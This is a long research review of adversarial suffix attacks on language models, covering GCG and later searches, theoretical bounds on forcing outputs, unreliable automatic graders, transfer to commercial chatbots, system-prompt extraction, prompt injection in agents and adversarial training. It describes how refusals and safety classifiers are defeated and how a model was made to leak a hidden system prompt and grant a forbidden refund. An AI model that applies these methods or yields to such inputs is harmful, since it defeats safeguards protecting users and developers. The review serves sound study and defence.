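Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023, to express the negative side of the trait agreeableness, then prompted the original with text sampled from the copy. The theory, fitted to measurements of how quickly the two models converged, predicted that the original's behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. Llama's default system message delayed the change by about one sentence.

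Across their experiments, plausible values of β ran from 5 to 20, so one sentence could multiply the odds by 150 to almost 500 million. β was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. These results concern the tone and opinions of a persona, and it is less clear that prompts would elicit detailed technical knowledge in the same way.

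Many-shot jailbreaking allows a more direct test of the odds update. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), this has worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived a curve from repeated Bayesian updates and fitted it to the probability of a behaviour after different numbers of examples. Instruction tuning lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, but with enough examples their weight still rose to its maximum, as the mixture picture predicts.

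Arora and colleagues' other results are less favourable to the theory. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted real models about as well as the Bayesian curve, with an average error of 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.163 for the Bayesian one. They do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. They also trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, then trained them further to favour one source. A little ordinary fine-tuning mainly changed the prior over the sources. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs, also changed how well the models could predict text from each source. Training can therefore alter the components, and a theory in which only α changes does not cover that case.

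The theorem also requires a whole component that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. This condition is much stronger than the one in the usual summary, in which a long enough prompt can trigger any behaviour that keeps a non-zero probability. Almost every behaviour meets the weaker condition, because the last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero.

The condition on β also matters. Suppose the first sentence multiplies the odds by 10, the next by the square root of 10, the next by the fourth root of 10, and so on, because each sentence repeats much of the evidence in the earlier ones. The total factor never exceeds 100, so odds that start at one to a million stay below one to 10,000, however long the prompt is. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to a margin that decays as a power of the prompt's length, but the margin in this example decays faster.

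The theory may also be less applicable to chat models, because it treats the prompt as text that the model itself might have produced, whereas a chat template marks which text came from the user. Training could in principle teach a model to give less weight to the user's text as evidence about how the assistant behaves. This would correspond to a small β in the theory, and the attack would need a longer prompt or might fail.

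### Surjective networks

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) distinguishes two senses in which a model can reach an output. In the weak sense, the output has a non-zero probability, though it may almost never appear. In the stronger sense, some prompt makes the output almost certain. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) studies a version of the stronger sense. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, x³ is surjective, but x² is not because no real number has a square of −1.

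Whether a network is surjective can depend on its weights. A layer that only multiplies its input by its weights, for example, outputs zero for every input if all the weights are zero. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether a type of network is "almost always" surjective, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training is extremely unlikely to land on one. They allow a similarly negligible set of missed outputs. The answer depends on the block:

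| Block | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron (processes each token separately) | No |
| Attention (moves information between tokens) | No |
| Linear attention of the type called retention | Yes |
| Perceptron with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |
| Attention with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |

Pre-layer normalisation turns a block f into

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN rescales its input so that the result has a limited size. Because LN(x) is limited, so is f(LN(x)), and the block can only add a bounded correction to x. Suppose x is a single number, the correction always lies between −3 and 3, and the target is 5. At x = 2 the total is at most 5, and at x = 8 it is at least 5, so a continuous function must equal 5 somewhere in between. For longer lists of numbers the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves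 at least one point in place.

Modern transformers, the networks behind most language models, are stacks of such blocks. A chain of surjective functions is itself surjective, so the whole stack is too. Refusal training and unlearning normally change the weights but not the architecture, so neither can be expected to remove this surjectivity.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of random words, up to 50 words long, and used gradient descent to find an input vector for each position in turn. They succeeded for all 45 sequences. GPT-2 was trained before the articles were written, so the outputs must have come from the chosen vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that a model's ability to reproduce a copyrighted sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data, at least when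 the input is far from ordinary use.

### What changes when the input is text

The surjectivity theorem assumes that the attacker can place any vector at any position, but someone typing text can choose only from the embeddings in the vocabulary, perhaps 32,000 isolated points in a continuous space. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks such as GCG.

Generation adds another restriction, because a model's own output becomes part of its next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the map from a prompt to two successive output vectors is never surjective, even if the attacker can choose the prompt's vectors freely. The model receives the first output vector and adds only a bounded correction to it, so the second must lie within a fixed distance of the first. This rules out some pairs of vectors, but it does not show that any particular pair of words is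 impossible to elicit.

If a model always picks its most probable token, each prompt produces exactly one reply, so the number of prompts limits the number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens and 32,000³⁰ strings of 30 tokens, so these prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁵ of those strings. This count doesn't identify which strings are reachable, and the limit disappears if the attacker can use a longer prompt. *GenCtrl* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, also notes that discrete prompts make the set of reachable outputs countable. It tested current models and found that they are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks.

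Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. When they chose the token that actually came next in the passage, they succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models they tested. When they chose tokens uniformly from the model's full likelihood ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B. Some prompts made the least likely token the most likely. The search may have failed on the other tokens because no prompt of ten tokens or fewer works, or because it missed one that does.

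Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much k added tokens can correct the output of a single attention layer. If the fixed text pulls that output far enough from the target, the added tokens cannot bring it back. The limit grows in proportion to k, which again favours longer prompts.

### How many tokens an attacker can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared control through vectors with control through text. He changed the activations of the first few input tokens, just after the embedding step, and tried to make small open models output a random sequence exactly. The longest sequence he could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens he controlled:

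t_max = κ · a

where a is the number of controlled tokens and κ, the attack multiplier, depends on the model. κ was 24 for a model with 70 million weights, 128 for one with 1.4 billion and 105 for one with 2.8 billion. Controlling the activations of a single token was thus enough to dictate over 100 tokens in the two larger models.

Fort explains this by counting bits:

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂ V)

The attack resistance, χ, is the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit. Each token's activation consists of d numbers with p bits each, and specifying one output token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, one token's activation has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and an output token takes 15.6 bits, so an attacker who controlled one activation could dictate 525 tokens if each input bit fixed one output bit. The measured number was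 24 tokens, which implies that χ is about 22. Across the five Pythia models χ was between 15 and 25, and for another model, Phi-1, it was 49.

An attacker controls only 15.6 bits by choosing a token from the vocabulary, compared with 8,192 by setting its activation. On the same small model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to force one output token, so an input token gave roughly 200 times less control than an activation. Text was more efficient per bit, however, at 8.3 input bits per output bit. The weakness of text attacks therefore seems to come from how little information a token carries, which is why Fort calls tokenisation a very powerful defence. The defence is weaker in systems that insert images or retrieved documents directly as vectors.

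The eight-to-one ratio does not necessarily hold for other methods and models. Fort's search over text tried every token at each position but made only one pass through the positions, and his models were small and had no chat training. At his ratio, a 15-token suffix would control about two tokens, yet on Qwen-2.5-7B the best *Claudini* optimiser seems to have given ten random tokens a typical probability of about 76% each. A model that obeys an instruction to repeat a passage needs only about one input token per output token, plus the instruction.

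### Forcing an output and eliciting knowledge

A proof that an input exists does not provide a way to find it. The only input that works may be impossible to find with any practical search, or too long for the model to accept. Jiang and Haghtalab add that computational difficulty gives a defender little reassurance, because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful outputs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because the attacker can put harmless text in front of the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. That argument requires unlimited prompt length and assumes that the added text never stops the attack from working. A prompt can also be too short. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) shows that some error is unavoidable when a prompt carries too little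 information to identify the task.

A successful attack can force an output without eliciting knowledge. If every string has some input that forces the model to output it, then forcing a correct answer is no evidence that the model knew it, as the newspaper sentences from GPT-2 illustrate. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that when the target is an affirmative opening, only the text the model writes after that opening can reveal something the attacker did not know.

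Comparing two imaginary models shows how this distinction relates to the odds update. Both take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The first has learned the subject, but the prior odds that it answers like an expert are one to a million, and otherwise it guesses. The second never learned the subject and always guesses. It will still get ten questions right about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), so expert-looking answers have a non-zero probability in both models.

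Now suppose the prompt contains 14 questions with their correct answers. Each correct answer is four times as probable from an expert as from a guesser, so in the first model the odds of expert behaviour rise to about 268 to 1. That model will almost certainly answer a fifteenth question correctly, although the prompt contains no information about that question. The second model still has a 25% chance of answering it correctly. To get a correct answer from the second model, the attacker has to supply the answer, or at least a hint.

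The theorem of Wolf and colleagues covers only the first model. The guesser's chance of imitating an expert falls by a factor of four with each additional question, so no fixed α above zero can describe an expert component inside it for texts of all lengths. The theorem therefore assumes that the behaviour is still in the model and cannot be used to prove that it is. Surjectivity holds for both the expert and the guesser because it requires no assumption about what the model has learned.

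## Laboratory attacks on models trained to refuse

Laboratory experiments test whether a search can find an input that makes a particular model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The experimenter has white-box access and usually runs the search on the same model that receives the finished suffix, which is close to the most favourable situation an attacker could have.

Zou and colleagues ran the experiment that later work takes as its baseline. Their benchmark, AdvBench, contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. A string counts as elicited only if the model outputs it exactly. A behaviour is a request, and it counts if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. They attacked the first 100 of each on two chatbots from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which learned from ChatGPT's answers, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned extensively for safety. They also searched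 for one suffix that worked on 25 behaviours together and tried it on 100 new ones. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviours, one suffix each | Shared suffix, 25 training behaviours | Shared suffix, 100 new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
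| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GCG elicited 99 of the 100 behaviours from Vicuna, but AutoPrompt elicited 95, so Vicuna's weak refusals probably contributed as much to the high rate as the new algorithm did. The two methods differed clearly on Vicuna only when the model had to output exact strings. The relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA did badly on every test.

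On Llama-2, a suffix tuned to 25 requests at once worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, which is surprising because a suffix tuned to a single request worked only 56% of the time. This suggests that a working suffix may exist even when a search fails to find one.

### Three kinds of grader

Deciding whether a response is a "reasonable attempt" can require human judgement, which is expensive, so most experiments use an automatic grader. The simplest grader searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if the response contains none of them. Other experiments use a classifier trained to grade responses. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and later papers have adopted its requests and its classifier. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for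 Assurance and Security* (2026), this classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can also serve as the grader.

Lists of refusal phrases miss any refusal in unusual wording. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, tried a search to make a list of refusal messages unlikely. It succeeded, but Llama-2 still refused, using mock-Shakespearean English instead.

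Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, graded responses from two small models both ways. They used AdvBench and a set of harmful programming requests written by GPT-4o, and averaged over ten runs per request:

| Model | Requests | Success by phrase list | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
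| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Programming | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Programming | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The choice of grader can also make an attack seem improved. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the AdvBench success rate to 73.6% when graded with a phrase list, but the change was within the margin of error when graded by GPT-4o.

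Model graders disagree with each other as well. Rajput and Subramanyam graded attacks on Llama-2-13B-chat with both the HarmBench classifier and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that checks text against a safety policy. For an attack that uses small models to steer a larger one's output probabilities, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 65% and the OpenAI model gave 28%. The gap was smaller for Rajput and Subramanyam's own suffixes, at 97% and 85%.

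### Comparing graders with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contains the largest audit of the graders. It covers five attacks, including GCG and plain requests, on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-weight Gemma and Qwen3-32B. One automatic judge first flagged responses as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

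People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or 22%. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but its other figures show that the smaller count is the harmful one. The number of responses falls with each step from level 1 to level 5, so the two harmless levels must contain at least 40% of them.

Four other judges then graded a balanced sample of 2,746 of these responses and did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests, and 58% of those from the large Gemma. On several kinds of request, nearly all the judges agreed with each other but were consistently wrong.

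The near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases. The sample contains only responses that the first judge had flagged, so it leaves out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly. Accuracy over all responses would therefore be higher. But a reported success rate counts flagged responses as successes, so errors among them directly distort it.

A judge's false positives most distort the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 harmless responses will almost certainly include at least one false success. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a request, can use that many attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks by the usual measure, but the lowest when each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged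 responses that people also considered harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a genuine success than a request with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

A search that uses a judge's score as its objective may also learn to exploit the judge. When ordinary GCG was used on Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time. For GCG with the REINFORCE objective, which rewards high scores from a judge, the figure was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

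Judges can also miss harmful responses, which makes models look safer than they are. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as the style of a response could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. Some judges missed every harmful response that was designed to fool them.

### Compliance without a useful answer

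Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't show whether the answer is correct. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored the model's willingness to help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still receive a 5. Experimenters can't easily check whether weapons instructions are accurate, and they have good reasons not to try.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, so that they could attack the refusals and mark the answers. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusal to do mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. They found drops in accuracy across eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, and call this loss the jailbreak tax.

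An attack can impair a model's performance, which makes the recovered share, the fraction of a lost score that the attack restores, harder to interpret. Suppose an attack restores half of the score that a model lost through unlearning. Unlearning may have destroyed the other half of the knowledge, or the attack may have made the model worse at using what it still had. Running the same attack on the model before unlearning would help to distinguish the two.

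Attacks with the same binary success rate can produce responses that differ in relevance and harmfulness. Rajput and Subramanyam compared their attack, SALSA, with AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier suffix generator, on Mistral-7B, where an automatic judge had given both a success rate of 100%. They collected one successful response from each attack to each of 20 AdvBench requests, and four AI researchers rated the responses out of 5. SALSA's averaged 4.62 for relevance and 4.26 for harmfulness, while AmpleGCG-Plus's averaged 3.62 and 3.79. The raters did not test whether anything in the responses worked.

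One response that the SALSA paper presents as a success is a short script meant to get around security measures. The part shown in the paper defines a file name and a list of words, several of them copied from the suffix, but contains nothing that would bypass security measures. The model complied, but the most distinctive content in its answer came from the suffix.

### Model size and safety training

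Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Phrase lists were useless here because the reasoning rarely contains the usual apologies. GPT-4o judged that 4.0% of the AdvBench attacks and 12.3% of the attacks with programming requests succeeded. By the same measure, the AdvBench rates for the models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights were 62.6% and 39.9%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack.

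Three models are too few to support that conclusion. They come from three developers and had different safety training, and only the largest reasons before answering. Each search also tested only about 20,000 candidate suffixes, compared with 256,000 in GCG's original configuration, and a large model may need a longer search. The higher rate for programming requests suggests that GPT-OSS-20B's resistance depends partly on recognising a request as harmful, which is harder when the request resembles ordinary coding work.

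Comparing models of different sizes works better within one family. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports GCG attacks on the Pythia models across six tasks. On four, including one about spam, extra computing generally raised the attacker's success rate more slowly against larger models. On the other two, which involved matching passwords and comparing word lengths, size made almost no difference. These are old models and narrow tasks, but the results suggest that any benefit of size depends on the task.

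Attack success can also differ widely between models of similar size. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on other open models. Their best version of GCG succeeded on 93.2% of requests to Mistral-7B but only 7.2% of requests to Gemma-7B. A low success rate for suffixes optimised on another model is poor evidence of resistance, so the Gemma result does not show that its safety training was more effective. For example, suffixes that Xiao and colleagues optimised on Yi-1.5-9B worked on only 17% of requests to Llama-2, while a direct search on Llama-2 reached 78.7%.

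### Broader searches

*Breadth Beats Depth* mainly aimed to improve the search. GCG normally follows one suffix through a long series of changes. Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, instead runs several short searches, continues the most promising ones and picks the final suffix from all the results. When choosing which suffixes to keep, it gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, because a suffix can have a good average loss and still fail on the hardest requests.

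They optimised each suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200, with the HarmBench classifier as grader and three runs per method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rates were:

| Base method | Original search | With BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 66.8% |
| GJO (a version with a looser target) | 64.3% | 82.7% |

BOSS used the same total number of update steps as the original searches and took less than half the time. For GCG, applying the new criteria only when choosing which searches to continue gave 55.0%, and applying them only when choosing the final suffix gave 65.2%. Part of the improvement therefore came from picking a better suffix from those the search had already found.

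The input template in this experiment also asks the model outright to start with the target text, so the results are not due to the suffix alone. This applies to every method in the table and should not explain the differences between them, but the absolute rates are not comparable with those of Zou and colleagues. In one of the paper's examples of a failed GCG attack, Llama-2 refuses in archaic English, much as it did for Geiping and colleagues two years earlier.

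### Suffixes from a learned distribution

SALSA's generator learned from suffixes that GCG had found for three open models, about three quarters of them for Gemma-2-2B. Rajput and Subramanyam tested its transfer to other models, although the original GCG searches needed white-box access. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged any of the responses. The success rate was 96% on Llama-2-13B-chat and 100% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

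The number of attempts explains most of this. On Llama-2-13B-chat, a single suffix per request succeeded only 5% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the success rate would rise as follows:

| Suffixes per request | Expected with independent attempts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 54% | 48% |
| 25 | 72% | 73% |
| 50 | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The observed rates are close to this simple model's predictions, so SALSA seems to produce many weak suffixes and very few dependable ones. This is still serious for developers, since 100 suffixes take a fraction of a second to generate. Relying on many attempts also makes the measured success rate sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently of one another, 63% of requests would count as successes after 100 attempts even if the model never complied.

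SALSA reached 100% on all three newer models that Rajput and Subramanyam tried: Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. None of the training suffixes came from the model families of the last two. This suggests that neither size nor recent safety training is enough to stop such attacks. Rajput and Subramanyam did not run a control that sent these models the same requests 100 times without a suffix, so it is unclear how much the suffixes added.

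There is less evidence on reasoning models. The 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B comes from a short search, but *Claudini* reports a much stronger attack on a related model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons about whether a message breaks a safety policy. The best of 33 existing methods made it accept 47.5% of harmful requests that the search had not used, and an optimiser designed by an AI agent reached 80%. This attack makes the model misclassify a request but does not extract hazardous information, so its success rates are not comparable with the 4.0%. None of these experiments ran a full-length search for harmful answers on a model that reasons before answering, so neither the high success rates on older chatbots nor the 4.0% is a reliable measure of how safe such models are.

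### Forcing outputs unrelated to refusal

Geiping and colleagues used GCG for a range of goals other than defeating refusals, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the simplest test, 256 tokens of attack text made the model output a chosen series of digits every time, although the normal probability of that output was practically zero. There is no reason to think the digits had been hidden in the model, because the attack text had ample room to specify them. A 15-digit number takes about 50 bits to specify, and 256 tokens chosen from the 25,420 available to the search can carry up to 3,700 bits.

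The same method made the model respond to a translation request with a web address the attacker had chosen. The attack text was all Chinese characters and made no sense in Chinese. One of the addresses was probably in the model's training data, but another was not in the data.

In another test, the model played a car dealer's customer-service assistant, with instructions never to grant a refund. With 64 tokens of attack text, it offered a full refund every time. Several of the refund attacks contain misspelt pieces of the sentence they make the model produce, scattered among code and foreign words. A related attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 succeeded 41% of the time.

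A hidden system prompt is a different case. Geiping and colleagues told the model not to reveal its instructions under any circumstances, then optimised a string on one set of system prompts and tested it on others. On average, the output reproduced about 90% of the hidden text. The string could not have contained the test prompts, because the search had never used them, and the model had not memorised them in training. The text came from the system prompt in the input, which the model could read but had been told to keep private. The attack therefore released suppressed information, although it overcame an instruction rather than unlearning.

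One group of adversarial strings even maximised the probability that the model would refuse, whatever text came before them. Another attack raised the average response length from 128 tokens to 6,019. Most of this output was gibberish, which was not in any useful sense hidden in the model or written into the suffix.

The same algorithm can force a refusal, a random number or the opening of a harmful answer, so only content that the search did not specify can be evidence of a hidden behaviour. Geiping and colleagues also found that longer targets need longer attack strings, and that the required length may grow faster than the length of the target. If so, a short suffix is unlikely to have supplied a long, detailed answer, and a correct answer of this kind more likely came from the model's weights.

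### What a failed search leaves open

The success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case because an attack tries a limited number of inputs, and the experiments give several reasons to expect the true figure to be higher. In Zou and colleagues' results for Llama-2, searching for a separate suffix for each request failed on 44% of requests, while one shared suffix failed on only 16% of new ones. Unless the new requests happened to be much easier, many of the separate searches must have failed even though a working suffix existed.

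The same thing happened when the search improved and the model stayed the same. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, ordinary GCG failed on 56% of requests, while BOSS failed on 21% with the same number of steps. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the best of the 33 methods available before *Claudini* failed on more than half of the requests, and a tester who had tried them all might reasonably have thought the search was exhaustive.

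The lower bound also depends on the grader. If most of the flagged responses are harmless, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the reported rate can exceed the true rate, in which case it is not a lower bound. To establish the bound, someone has to read the responses or check them against known answers.

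## Attacks on deployed and defended models

Most people who attack a commercial chatbot don't have its weights. They can try suffixes found on open models or search for new ones using only what the service returns. Developers have tried to train models to resist both approaches.

### Transfer from open models to commercial ones

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on open models transferred surprisingly well, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The success rates, in per cent, were:

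| Text sent to the model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
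| Success with any of these four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The highest figure for every model is in the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. A single suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4, which complied with 8% of them without an attack. PaLM-2 was allowed up to eight replies to each prompt, so its 66% allows for up to 32 replies per request. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2, while nearly half of the requests to Claude 1 succeeded. The figures also vary within the paper, which elsewhere gives 53.6% for GPT-4.

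Joining the suffixes made the attack more successful on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer prompt and returned a request for clarification. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

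### The dispute over universal suffixes

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised new suffixes on the same sets of open models and tried them on 13 open models. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain from adding a suffix was zero. All three models had undergone preference training on pairs of better and worse responses. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat.

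The two experiments measured success differently. Zou and colleagues reported the success rate for the best of several suffixes, or for any of them, and checked responses for refusal phrases to decide whether an attack had worked. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, subtracted the rate of harmful responses without a suffix, and judged responses with Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb", and tested many more open models with preference training.

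The method of counting probably explains much of the disagreement. If most searches produce a useless suffix and a few produce a good one, the average will be low, but an attacker who can try several suffixes will still often succeed. The choice of requests is a less likely explanation, because Meade and colleagues tested transfer on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. The 2023 result therefore seems to hold for some pairs of models, but it does not suggest that a suffix found on one model will usually work on another.

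Preference-trained models also resisted suffixes that Meade and colleagues had optimised on them directly. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, such suffixes raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. Many of the searches had not succeeded on any request when they reached their 24-hour limit. Better searches, such as Xiao and colleagues' BOSS, have since worked on most requests to the 7-billion-parameter version, so some of this apparent resistance came from weak searches.

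Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers written by its preference-trained version. The copy gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0% for the original, but GCG found working suffixes for the copy within a few steps. A model can therefore pass ordinary refusal tests and still be easy to attack, so such tests are poor evidence that a behaviour is gone.

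### What later tests of transfer found

How well suffixes transfer between two models also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, the less aligned of the two models, than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama. An attacker may therefore do better by optimising suffixes on a model that is hard to attack.

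*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested newer models on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. The search for suffixes used Qwen3-4B, and the test included only tasks on which the suffixes had worked at least some of the time on that model. They succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models. Even on these tasks, they mostly failed on other model families. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes tuned to one task succeeded 1.9% of the time and universal suffixes 7.7%.

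Searching for longer does not necessarily produce a suffix that works better on other requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a lower loss. Suffixes from only ten steps of GCG worked on 30% of other requests to an undefended Mistral model. The paper attributes this to a long search fitting the suffix too closely to the original request, much as Zou and colleagues' suffixes seemed to overfit to the models they came from.

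Attacks in ordinary language appear to transfer between models better than strings of apparently random tokens. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes conversational prompts that an automated search developed against one open model. The same prompts, unchanged, worked at high rates on closed frontier models from other developers. Random-token strings may depend more on the details of a particular model than a misleading conversation does, although the two papers did not test the same models or requests.

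### Searching without gradients

A commercial service may return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats access to these probabilities as a separate level, between having the weights and seeing only text.

An attacker can use these probabilities to run a random search, keeping only the changes that make an affirmative opening more likely. The attacker can measure progress long before the replies change. If the chance of an affirmative opening rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the model will still almost always refuse, but the attacker knows the change helped.

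Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used a search of this kind in 2024 against leading models of the time. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, later compared it with GCG on three open models without added defences, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | GCG | Gradient-free search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 77% |

The table shows that an attacker can do very well without gradients, but it does not show that gradients are useless, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. If a service stops reporting probabilities, the attacker can have another language model score the replies, which is less precise but still guides the search somewhat.

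### Training models to resist the search

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data and teaches the model to respond safely to them. It blocks attacks that resemble those in the data. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect them against new ones. Meaningful robustness came only from optimising fresh attacks against the model throughout training, and even then it covered only the type of attack used. Repeating a GCG search throughout the training of a large language model would take a very large amount of computation.

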